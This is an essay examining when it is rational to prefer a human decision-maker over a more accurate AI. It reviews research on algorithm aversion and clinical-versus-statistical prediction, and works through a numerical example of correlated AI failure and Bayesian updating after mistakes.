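# When it is rational to prefer a human decision-maker to a more accurate AI

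## The question and the terms it needs

Algorithm aversion is the preference for human judgment, whether one's own or someone else's, over an algorithm. In the strict sense, people keep this preference even though they know the algorithm performs better. Psychologists have mostly treated it as a harmful mistake, but some people who hold it can give reasons, and their reasons seem strongest when a decision can kill someone. The question is when the preference is a bias and when it is a sensible response to something that a count of mistakes doesn't measure.

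A choice between two decision-makers will serve as the example throughout. An organisation has 1,000 decisions of one kind to make, each of which will turn out right or wrong: whether a patient can safely go home, say, or whether a vehicle on a road is a military target. It can give all of them to trained people or all of them to an AI. The people err in 10% of cases, and they err independently, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. They will make about 100 mistakes. The AI will make 60 on average, but two very different possibilities lie behind that average. There is a 96% chance that the system has no shared flaw (a defect that touches many decisions at once), and then it errs in 3.75% of cases. There is a 4% chance that it has one, and then it errs in 60%. The expected number of mistakes is

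0.96 × 37.5 + 0.04 × 600 = 36 + 24 = 60.

Nobody can tell beforehand which of the two systems the organisation has bought. On average, the AI makes 40 fewer mistakes than the people in every 1,000 decisions, so on that measure anyone who still chooses the people needs to justify the choice.

The AI's accuracy advantage is the difference between the human's error rate and the AI's on a stated set of cases, which here is four percentage points. The flawed system's 600 mistakes would be a correlated failure, meaning errors that tend to occur together because many decisions depend on the same system, data or method.

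### What "more accurate" can mean

The words "on a stated set of cases" matter because "more accurate" can mean several things. In the example, it means more accurate on average over both possibilities. The organisation will see about 38 mistakes or about 600, and almost certainly not the average of 60.

The claim that an AI is more accurate usually rests on past cases with known outcomes. Suppose the flaw appears only in circumstances that those cases didn't include. The AI's measured error rate will then be 3.75% whether or not it has the flaw, and the organisation will measure an advantage of 6.25 percentage points when it should expect four.

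It also matters which human the AI is compared with. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, cite research on bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Algorithms did better than all but the top 10% of judges, who outperformed them. A defendant might therefore be right to prefer a particular judge, if there were some way to know beforehand that the judge was in that top 10%.

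In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the preference its name, people forecast the "success" of business students. Success was an equally weighted mix of grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years on. This mix is a sensible stand-in for what an admissions office wants, but a model can predict it very well and still miss part of the real goal.

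Finally, an error rate counts all mistakes equally, but some are worse than others. Sending a sick patient home, for example, is worse than keeping a healthy one overnight. If each of the AI's mistakes did twice the harm of a human one, its 60 mistakes would do as much harm as 120 human mistakes, and the people, who make 100, would be the better choice. The AI and the people would do equal harm if each AI mistake were about 1.7 times (100/60) as harmful as a human one.

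In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published what may be the oldest comparison of a formula with expert judgment, a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had released on parole. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many men undecided, while the tally gave an answer for everyone. Grove and Meehl conclude that the tally did better. That seems fair, though a parole board that cared mainly about not holding back men who would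 have done well could have reached a different conclusion.

### Formulas against experts

Burgess's result was typical. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert judges the evidence, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. By Grove and Meehl's later account, the formula equalled or beat the expert in every study. Meehl had originally scored one study for the experts, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.

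Many of the formulas were crude, and the experts often had more information. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of first-year college students after interviewing each student and reading test scores, personality inventories and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high-school record did about as well for women and better for men. A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia compared the predictions of a 30-item scale with those of the psychiatric staff. The scale correctly identified about 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, and the staff about 52%.

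A "proper" linear model gives each piece of evidence the weight that best fits past data. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes (1979) presented evidence that even models with equal weights beat clinical intuition when the task is to predict one number from others. Ten years later, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the comparisons again. Dietvorst and colleagues summarize this work as showing that experts did worse than simple linear models at clinical diagnosis, forecasting graduate students' success and other predictions.

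The standard figures come from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier tally of the same studies, Grove and Meehl found only eight that clearly favoured the experts. Those eight had no subject or type of expert in common, which was disappointing because one aim of the work was to find areas where experts excel. Any bias in the comparison favoured the experts, because both methods had to predict for the same people and the formula never had information that the expert lacked.

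A simple sum does so well partly because people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and he fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings. Every equation predicted the actual diagnosis better than the clinician it was based on. The clinicians had a usable rule but applied it inconsistently.

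In more than half of the 136 studies, the formula had no substantial lead, so the accurate summary is that formulas match or beat experts. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper (Meehl calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a clerk with a formula). But when the two tie, someone who prefers the human spends more money without losing accuracy.

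Burgess's tally was also simple enough for a prisoner to have checked with a pencil. Many current AI systems are opaque, which here means that people cannot find out, in terms they can use, why a system gave the output it gave. The old studies are good evidence about the accuracy of formulas, but much weaker evidence about whether people should accept a verdict that nobody can explain to them.

### When the preference could be an error

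Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish three situations that people call "algorithm aversion," in which someone prefers a human to an algorithm. In the first, the algorithm generally outperforms people, either at the task or in the wider domain. In the second, it is unknown which performs better. In the third, people perform better. Preferring the human is clearly not a mistake in the third case, and it may or may not be one in the second. Only in the first might it be a clear mistake.

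Sunstein and Gaffe write that algorithm aversion "appears to be" a serious mistake. They explain in a footnote that they hedge because there might be a good reason to favour a human judge in a particular case. Meehl gave the classic example. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would overrule the formula. Grove and Meehl accept this, but warn that if experts were right more often than not when they departed from the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, and studies show that they are not.

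In the running example, whether the organisation knows that the AI is better depends on its evidence. If it knows all the numbers, it knows that the AI is better on average. If it has only a test on past cases, it may think it knows this when the real comparison is still uncertain.

The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, is giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. It too can be sensible or mistaken.

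### Kinds of reason, and whose reason it is

An instrumental reason to prefer a decision-maker concerns the outcomes of that choice, for example that the AI might fail on everyone at once. A non-instrumental reason would hold even if the outcomes were the same or somewhat worse. Sunstein and Gaffe describe someone who plans a holiday without an algorithm that would choose better, because planning is part of the fun. They also describe people who feel that a human ought to decide on bail or asylum, however well a machine would do it. They note that the holiday planner's wish to exercise their own agency explains why someone would rather choose for themselves than use an algorithm, but not why they would prefer another person to an algorithm.

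Evidence about outcomes can refute an instrumental reason. If someone wants human doctors because they believe human doctors save more lives, evidence that they don't removes that reason. Such evidence cannot refute a non-instrumental reason, but it can show how much worse the outcomes would be if we acted on it. In the running example, choosing the people leads to an average of 40 extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions, and anyone who gives a non-instrumental reason for choosing them has to be willing to say that it justifies those mistakes.

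Some considerations, such as avoiding responsibility gaps, belong under both headings. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because nobody could have foreseen or controlled a machine's behaviour. One might want to avoid such gaps because people take more care when they will have to answer for their decisions. One might also think that the victim of a wrong decision is owed somebody who answers for it, whether or not this makes anyone more careful.

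A preference for a human decision-maker may also be rational for one party but not for another. The decision subject is the person about whom a decision is made, such as a patient, a defendant or someone in a target area. Professionals, institutions and the public have their own interests, which can conflict. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss a study in which ride-share drivers ignored an algorithm's advice about where to wait for passengers. The algorithm aimed to make the best use of all the drivers together, not to raise the income of the driver reading the advice, so some drivers may have been right to ignore it, even though this looks like aversion to algorithms. Professionals may also resist algorithms for reasons that don't benefit the people they serve. Grove and Meehl's examples include fear of losing one's job and injured pride.

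Similarly, in the running example, a patient could rationally want the AI while the hospital rationally declined to use it. A patient who faces a single decision has a 10% chance of a wrong one from the people and a 6% chance from the AI, whether or not other patients' errors would come at the same time. The hospital's managers and the public that relies on the hospital have to think about the day when 600 decisions go wrong.

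### Between the human and the machine

The choice between a human and an AI is rarely all or nothing. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and a person must approve it before it takes effect. This is meant to combine the machine's accuracy with a person's judgment and responsibility for the decision. How well it does so depends on how the person reviews the recommendations. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 recommendations would leave the organisation with the AI's error rate, including the 4% chance of 600 mistakes.

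An autonomous weapon is at the other end. Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human input. People still decide to build it, buy it and switch it on, but no person decides whether to attack a particular target.

### Two opposed answers

On one view, preferring the less accurate human is a bias, and an especially bad one when the stakes are high. Grove and Meehl defend this view against the objection that prediction by formula treats people as objects and takes away their dignity. They argue that caring about someone means wanting what is good for them, so anyone with power over another person's future should use the method most likely to get the decision right. A practitioner who picks a worse method because it feels warmer is using the patient to serve the practitioner's own feelings. The objection, in their words, has "a spurious appearance of humaneness but is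 in fact inhumane". In the running example, choosing the people means about 40 more wrong decisions, each affecting someone. A patient wrongly sent home gains nothing from the fact that a human made the decision. Sunstein and Gaffe add that if aversion to algorithms is strongest for grave decisions, it does its damage where accuracy matters most.

On the other view, the number of mistakes is only one of the things worth knowing about a decision-maker. It also matters whether mistakes happen one at a time, so that others can notice and repair them, or by the hundred. Other considerations are whether someone has to answer for the mistakes and whether the person harmed can learn why they happened. A person may also hold that no machine should decide to kill a human being, however rarely it picks the wrong one. Someone with these concerns can know exactly how much more accurate the AI is and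 still choose the people, accepting the extra 40 mistakes to get something else they have reason to want.

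## What experiments on algorithm aversion have found

Someone who chooses the less accurate human may not know that the AI is more accurate, may know it but doubt that it applies to their own case, or may accept it and want a human anyway. Psychologists have tried to separate these possibilities by controlling what participants learn about a machine before they choose, and sometimes by paying them to choose well.

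### Watching a model make mistakes

In all their experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues offered participants a bonus for accurate forecasts and asked them to choose whether it would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Before choosing, some participants made practice forecasts and learned the right answers, others watched the model make forecasts, others did both, and a control group did neither.

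In Study 1, participants in a business school's laboratory estimated past MBA students' percentile rank among their classmates. They had eight facts about each student, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. After 15 practice rounds, which the control group skipped, they chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten paid rounds. Each chosen forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. In Study 2, everyone saw how both they and the model performed, and only the payment rule varied. Studies 3a and 3b were run online, and participants made a single paid forecast in a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Study 4 used the MBA task again, but participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

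| Study | Participants | Human alternative | Average error (model / human) | Average bonus (model / human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, MBA students | 361 | Oneself | 22.1 / 26.6 percentiles | $1.78 / $1.38 |
| 2, MBA students | 206 | Oneself | 22.6 / 28.6 percentiles | $1.77 / $1.09 |
| 3a, airline passengers | 410 | Oneself | 4.5 / 8.9 ranks | $0.48 / $0.31 |
| 3b, airline passengers | 1,036 | Oneself | 4.3 / 8.3 ranks | $0.49 / $0.30 |
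| 4, MBA students | 354 | A stranger | 22.0 / 26.6 percentiles | $1.79 / $1.38 |

The model was the better bet in every condition of every study. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Across the studies, most of the people who had watched it chose the human. In Study 3b, the effect remained even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. In this group, 55% of those who had watched the model chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. Watching the human make mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human, although the human's mistakes were larger.

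The people who saw both forecasters are the most interesting, because they had evidence about which was better. Of these 741 participants, 610 saw the model beat the human in practice. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts, though in Study 3a this difference could have been chance. (Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger Study 3b partly because some similar studies before 3a had given weaker results.)

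In Study 1, people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model put this at 28%. The true figure was about 18%, since the model earned $1.78 on average over ten $1 rounds. Watching the model therefore made people's estimates of it more realistic, which suggests that they were not simply overreacting to its mistakes. They were slower to correct their estimates of themselves. People who had practised still expected to come that close 27% to 32% of the time, when the real figure was about 14%.

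Participants who had watched only the model came to believe, on average, that they forecast better than it did. This belief was false, but it gave them a reason to choose their own forecasts. Participants who had watched both forecasters still estimated a higher hit rate for the model, 37% against 32%, but were among the least likely to choose it, which is much harder to defend as a way of winning a bonus.

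Most participants who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human. Participants also rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That could be a sensible reason to rely on a person over a whole career, but it didn't help in the paid rounds of these studies, which gave no feedback. In Study 2, fewer people chose the model when a forecast could miss by as much as 20 percentiles and still earn money than when the payment rule was stricter. People with the easier target were more confident in themselves, but no less confident in the model.

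Dietvorst and colleagues also considered whether people choose human forecasters because they hope for a perfect forecast. The control group in Study 3b did have high expectations of the model, predicting that it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. However, participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to be perfect, so this hope can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and Bharti later developed a related idea for very uncertain tasks.

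### Whose judgment the algorithm competes with

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite result. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The measure was how far people moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In one experiment, everyone received the same advice, an average of earlier participants' answers, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

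In three experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. When they guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 45% and other people's advice 30%. The weights were 37% and 21% for forecasts of songs' positions in the charts, and 38% and 26% for predictions of how much one stranger would be attracted to another. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected algorithm aversion.

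The two sets of experiments are compatible. Logg and colleagues gave participants no record of the algorithm's mistakes, and they point out that people in the earlier studies who had no such record also favoured the model or were indifferent. They then reused the airline task, still without a performance record, and varied only the human alternative. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% of people chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in a stranger's.

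Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore ordinary overconfidence. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program is trusting their own judgment, so only a patient who asks for a doctor instead clearly prefers a human decision-maker as such. The 88% figure suggests that this preference is weak when the human is a random member of the public. But patients and defendants usually face a trained professional, so the comparison is less informative about them.

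Logg and colleagues asked 70 professionals who worked in US national security to forecast events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When given algorithmic advice, they made less accurate forecasts than 301 members of the public, who relied on it more.

People can also show algorithm appreciation and still greatly underuse an algorithm's advice. In a further experiment, one group received the guess of one random person and another received an algorithm's average of 314 people's guesses. The best policy is to give a single person's guess a weight of about 50% and the average of 314 guesses nearly 100%. Participants gave the person 24% and the algorithm 34%, so they favoured the algorithm but fell much further short of the best weight for it.

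### Subjective tasks and unusual patients

Algorithm aversion also depends on the kind of task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, describe six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they placed Facebook advertisements that offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithmic one. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

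Castelo and colleagues think the reason is that dating seems subjective, and people assume machines are bad at anything that needs intuition or emotion. To test this, they asked all participants to forecast a stock index, but told some that share prices depend on numerical indicators and others that feelings and intuition drive them. Participants' reliance on the algorithm scored 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. The gap nearly disappeared when participants had also read about algorithms that make art and music and understand emotions.

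On this account, people avoid the algorithm for an instrumental reason, which is that they think it will do the job badly. Yet Castelo and colleagues report that people are less convinced by evidence of better performance when a task seems subjective. They may be stubborn, or they may reasonably suspect that the measure of performance leaves out part of what they want. It is unclear, for example, what it would mean for an algorithm to be 10% more accurate at finding someone a partner.

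Medical patients have a related worry that an AI will pay less attention than a doctor would to what is particular to their case, which Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call uniqueness neglect. In their experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance went away when the researchers described the care as personalised, when participants considered care for someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

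The worry that an AI will ignore what is unusual about a patient vanished when the patient was someone else. This counts against the worry, because such an AI would be just as risky for other people. A patient may know things about themselves that no record contains, like the professor with the broken leg in Meehl's example. But that favours the doctor only if the doctor would use the information well, and the old comparisons of experts with formulas give some reason to doubt that.

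Longoni and colleagues also ran three experiments in which participants compared two providers for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or a pacemaker implant. The first provider was always human, and the second was either human or an AI. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined the published averages in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*. The averages favoured the AI whenever it was more accurate. They were 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25 when its record was slightly better than the human's, and 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48 when its record was much better.

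Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had claimed better performance won less favour for an AI than for a second human, not that people always reject medical AI. People see it as a disadvantage that a provider is a machine, and weigh this against accuracy and price. In another of their experiments, participants chose among providers that differed in all three respects. Whether the provider was human mattered most, followed closely by accuracy, with price well behind. However, the accuracy rates ranged only from 81% to 87%, and a wider range would probably have made accuracy matter most.

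Both sides seem to be right. These participants preferred a human but would accept an algorithm with a good enough record, which isn't obviously irrational. The remaining questions are whether they had a good reason to prefer a human, and whether they required too good a record before accepting an algorithm.

### Moral decisions and grave consequences

The medical experiments mostly concerned people's own treatment. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked who should be allowed to make decisions on which other people's lives or freedom depend. In their first study, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves decisions of life and death. Some were told that a human driver would make these decisions in a new model of car, and others that an autonomous computer program would. Participants rated how permissible this was on a five-point scale,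 and the average was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program. The difference is 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. But the descriptions gave no error rates, so participants may have objected to machines as such or just assumed that this one would drive badly.

Bigman and Gray found the same aversion for parole, medical and military decisions. In *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines*, Dinerstein describes the medical case as an operation to correct paralysis that carried a 5% risk of death, and the military case as a drone attack that injured or killed civilians. Statistically, the belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel partly explained the aversion.

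In some of their later studies, Bigman and Gray told participants how the decision had turned out, to check whether people objected to machines only because they expected worse decisions. Even when the result was good, participants thought it less appropriate for a machine to have decided than for a human. This is some evidence of a non-instrumental reason, but it isn't conclusive. One good result is weak evidence of how often a decision-maker gets things right, so participants could have accepted that the decision turned out well and still thought it too risky to let a machine make it.

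Bigman and Gray then looked for ways to reduce the aversion. Giving the machine only an advisory role helped, but describing it as more able to feel did not. Describing it as more expert helped only when the description made its advantage over the human especially prominent. So at least some people who object to machines making moral decisions will object less when they learn that the machine is better, provided the information is hard to miss.

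*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which students at a German university chose between an algorithm and a less accurate human expert. Each student played a businessperson deciding which of the two should carry out a service. The service was one of six, three of them grave (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and three less grave (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). Before choosing, the students were told that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%. They received €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average (0.70 × €4 − 0.60 × €4).

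Filiz and colleagues found that people chose the human expert more often when the consequences were more serious, although one might have expected them to think harder in those cases and drop an unhelpful habit. The researchers call this pattern the tragedy of algorithm aversion because it makes success less likely when it matters most.

The analysis excluded anyone who failed the test questions twice, so ignorance about which option was more accurate can't explain why students chose the expert. Filiz and colleagues treat every such choice as an anomaly, because the algorithm paid better. But a student who thinks that a person ought to read criminal files could choose the expert for that reason and give up 40 cents, and the reasons for wanting a human may be stronger for a criminal case than for a recipe. The results don't distinguish this student from one who panicked at the word "criminal".

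### Two meta-analyses

In 2025 two teams each combined the results of more than 160 studies. Both measured preferences in standard deviations, with positive numbers when people favoured the AI and negative numbers when they favoured the human. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people's preferences depend on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. People favoured the AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (effect size 0.27), and favoured the human otherwise (effect size 0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as a task where people favour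 AI. It gives skin cancer diagnosis as one where they don't, even when the AI performs as well as a doctor or better, because they want personal attention.

A supplementary analysis by Qin and colleagues, without eight outlying results, gives all four combinations:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
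| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The −0.43 is the most relevant figure for whether people still prefer a human when the AI is more accurate. Where the AI seemed more capable but the task seemed personal, people preferred a human about as strongly as they did where the AI seemed less capable. But this figure comes from only 27 results, and a group of coders, not the participants, rated the AI's capability for each type of task, so some participants may have thought the AI was worse.

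Qin and colleagues also sorted tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, a distinction close to the one Castelo and colleagues draw. These ratings did not predict where people would favour AI.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average preference for humans, with an effect of −0.21. They estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20, a huge aversion to AI, to +0.78, a strong appreciation of it.

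The type of decision accounts for some of the spread. The average was −0.12 in operations and management, −0.19 in healthcare, −0.40 in social welfare and −0.45 in law and public safety. The average in transport was −0.80, but it came from only seven results. People preferred human experts to AI by 0.27 but were indifferent between AI and non-experts, which fits the 88% of participants who chose an algorithm over a stranger. They objected more to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than to AI with a limited role (−0.05).

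The evidence that the stakes affect aversion is weaker than the experiment by Filiz and colleagues suggests. The average effect was −0.28 for decisions with serious consequences and −0.17 for other decisions, a difference that could be due to chance. The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest toward robots (−0.83, from 13 results), whereas Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for disembodied algorithms.

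Aversion averaged 0.42 in research from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in research from 2020 onwards. In the recent research, it was almost exactly zero when researchers asked for judgments, such as of competence, but still 0.17 for feelings and 0.19 for behaviour. If people now rate AI as highly as humans and still lean towards humans, doubts about competence can't be the main reason for the remaining aversion.

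The average rose with the AI's relative performance, from −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human to −0.23 when they were equal and −0.11 when the AI was better. The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it ought to be well above zero if people cared only about performance. People seem to have been close to indifferent between a human and a better AI. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025), a third meta-analysis, covers 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing. It similarly concludes that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance.

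### Experiments with chatbots

Few of these studies involved anything like a current language model. The research that Zehnle and colleagues collected ends in 2023, and the studies that Qin and colleagues list end in 2022. Newer experiments have had more mixed results, and several have found no aversion.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, starts from a model that separates two sources of aversion. Someone evaluates an answer from a human or an AI. They begin with a belief about the average quality of answers from that source, μ, and then get an imperfect impression of this particular answer, s. Under the model's assumptions, their estimate of the answer's quality is a weighted average:

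estimated quality = (a × μ + b × s) / (a + b),

where a is the precision of the prior belief and b the precision of the impression. They approve the answer if the estimate is at least c, a number that is higher for sources they dislike.

Suppose someone expects human answers to score 70 and AI answers 60, and reads an answer that seems worth 65. If their prior belief and their impression of the answer are equally precise, they will rate it 67.5 when it comes from a human and 62.5 when it comes from an AI. If the impression is ten times as precise, the ratings are about 65.5 and 64.5. Good information about quality therefore reduces an aversion that comes from beliefs, but not one that comes from c, because a person who dislikes taking answers from an AI will still require a better answer from it.

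In a preregistered online experiment, Antoniou had participants mark five answers to economic questions as correct or incorrect. Some read that economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour the economists. The simplest explanation is that they thought economists and chatbots were about equally capable and had no particular preference for either. A belief that the chatbots were more capable could also have offset a dislike of them, but Antoniou found no sign of this.

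Antoniou also reviews recent studies that found little or no aversion. Germann and Merkle found that investors cared about returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as intermediary. Buchanan and Hickman found that people were equally sceptical of human and AI writers once they knew which had written a text. Schaap and colleagues found little aversion in finance or dating, even though dating had produced the large gap in clicks on Facebook. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, however, found that people relied on algorithms more after learning how well the algorithms performed, but still less than they should have.

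These null results are mostly about money and information, so they leave open whether people would let a chatbot decide about parole. On moral questions, Myers and Everett (2025) report in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people expect an artificial adviser to be more willing than a human one to accept harm to some for a greater total benefit, which is roughly what "utilitarian" means here. People also distrust utilitarian advisers. Someone who rejects a machine's moral advice may therefore be rejecting the values they expect it to apply, and might also reject advice from a human who applied them.

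Self-interest can also play a part. Liu, Häubl and Castelo (2026), in *Consumers with Weaker Applications Are Less Receptive to Algorithmic Evaluation*, found that people with weaker applications are less willing to have an algorithm judge them. This could be rational, since greater accuracy hurts applicants who can succeed only if the evaluator makes a mistake.

### How rarely experiments grant the advantage

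Preferring a human is hardest to defend when the decision is grave and the person knows that the AI makes fewer mistakes, but experiments seldom test this case. Of the 440 results that Zehnle and colleagues collected, 275 were not classified by how the AI's performance compared with the human's, and only 35 involved an AI that performed better. Of all 440 results, 37% involved serious consequences. If the share were the same among those 35, about 13 would involve both a better AI and a grave decision.

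Most of the evidence is also what people say about imaginary cases. Of the 440 results, only 52 came from studies that gave participants a real incentive to answer truthfully or choose well, only 67 measured behaviour, and only 21 came from outside the laboratory or survey. In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, the accuracy advantage and the money were real to the participants, but the MRI patients were imaginary. A student who gives up 40 cents to have a doctor read an imaginary scan might choose differently if the scan were their own, and the medical comparisons that Pezzo and Beckstead reanalysed suggest that many people would.

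Inferring bias from these choices is also difficult because participants usually learn one number for each decision-maker, such as 70% or 60%, and nothing about correlated failure, accountability or opacity. Participants who care about these things have to guess, and if they choose the human because of them, the choice looks the same in the data as one made out of habit.

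## When turning away from the better performer is a mistake

Choosing a human over a more accurate AI shows bias only if the person made an error in reaching that choice. They may have ignored evidence about who performs better, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or understood it and then chosen in a way that defeats their own aims. Someone who makes none of these errors but accepts extra mistakes for the sake of something else they value isn't biased, though their values may be bad.

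We can test whether people are ignoring evidence by asking what track record would make them switch to the AI. Anyone who says they prefer a human for the sake of accuracy should be able to describe one, and if they can't, accuracy isn't their real reason.

By this test, few participants in the forecasting experiments ignored the evidence, since watching the model changed what they chose. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage would win people over, such as a model getting every forecast exactly right. In the airline studies, the model's errors were about half the size of the participants' own, which wasn't enough. A more promising criticism is that people drew the wrong conclusion from what they saw.

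### What one mistake reveals

Dietvorst and colleagues introduce their idea with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug this off, but if a satellite navigation system had suggested the detour, many would become reluctant to use the system again. Whether that reluctance is unreasonable depends on how long they have had the system.

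Suppose that the organisation in the running example switches on its AI and the first decision is wrong. Of every 1,000 organisations in this position, 40 have bought a system with a shared flaw, and 24 of those see a mistake on the first decision. The other 960 have a sound system, and 36 of them see one. The chance that an organisation which sees a mistake has the flawed system is therefore 24 out of 60, or 40%, up from 4%. The AI's expected error rate on the next decision is now

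0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 3.75% = 26.25%.

The people err in 10% of cases, so the organisation should go back to them, at least for now, although the AI was the better choice a moment earlier.

Correct decisions quickly restore confidence in the AI. The flawed system errs in 60% of its decisions and the sound one in 3.75%, so each mistake multiplies the odds of a flaw by 16 (60/3.75), while each correct decision multiplies them by about 0.42 (40/96.25). The AI is the better choice whenever the probability of a flaw is below one in nine.

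| Record so far | Probability of a shared flaw | Expected error rate on the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions | 4% | 6% |
| 1 mistake in 1 | 40% | 26% |
| 1 mistake in 2 | 22% | 16% |
| 1 mistake in 3 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 1 mistake in 5 | 2% | 4.8% |
| 1 mistake in 20 | About 1 in 26 million | 3.75% |

After one mistake in 20 decisions, the AI looks better than it did before anyone used it, so an organisation would be clearly wrong to drop it at that point.

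A mistake by one of the people wouldn't have the same effect. The organisation already knows that they err independently in 10% of cases, so one more mistake teaches it nothing about the rest. The organisation is therefore right to lose more confidence in the AI than in the people after the same mistake, a pattern that Dietvorst and colleagues describe as a cause of algorithm aversion. But it is right because it knows less about the AI, so a newly hired doctor with no track record deserves similar caution, while a machine with a long track record does not.

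The calculation also assumes that the organisation knows how many decisions the system has made. People who hear about a machine's mistake in the news usually don't know this. Over 1,000 decisions, even the sound system is practically certain to make a mistake, so learning only that it has made one provides almost no evidence about whether it is sound. It is very natural, but wrong, to update as if the mistake had come on the first decision.

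A long record can mislead too. If the flaw shows only in circumstances that haven't come up yet, 20 decisions can't rule it out. It may also be wrong to assume that the system must be either the sound one or the flawed one. If it made five mistakes in 20 decisions, the same arithmetic would still give an expected error rate of about 8% and favour the AI, because five mistakes are too few for the flawed system. But five is also far too many for the sound system, so anybody who saw that record should suspect a third kind of system and stop relying on the calculation.

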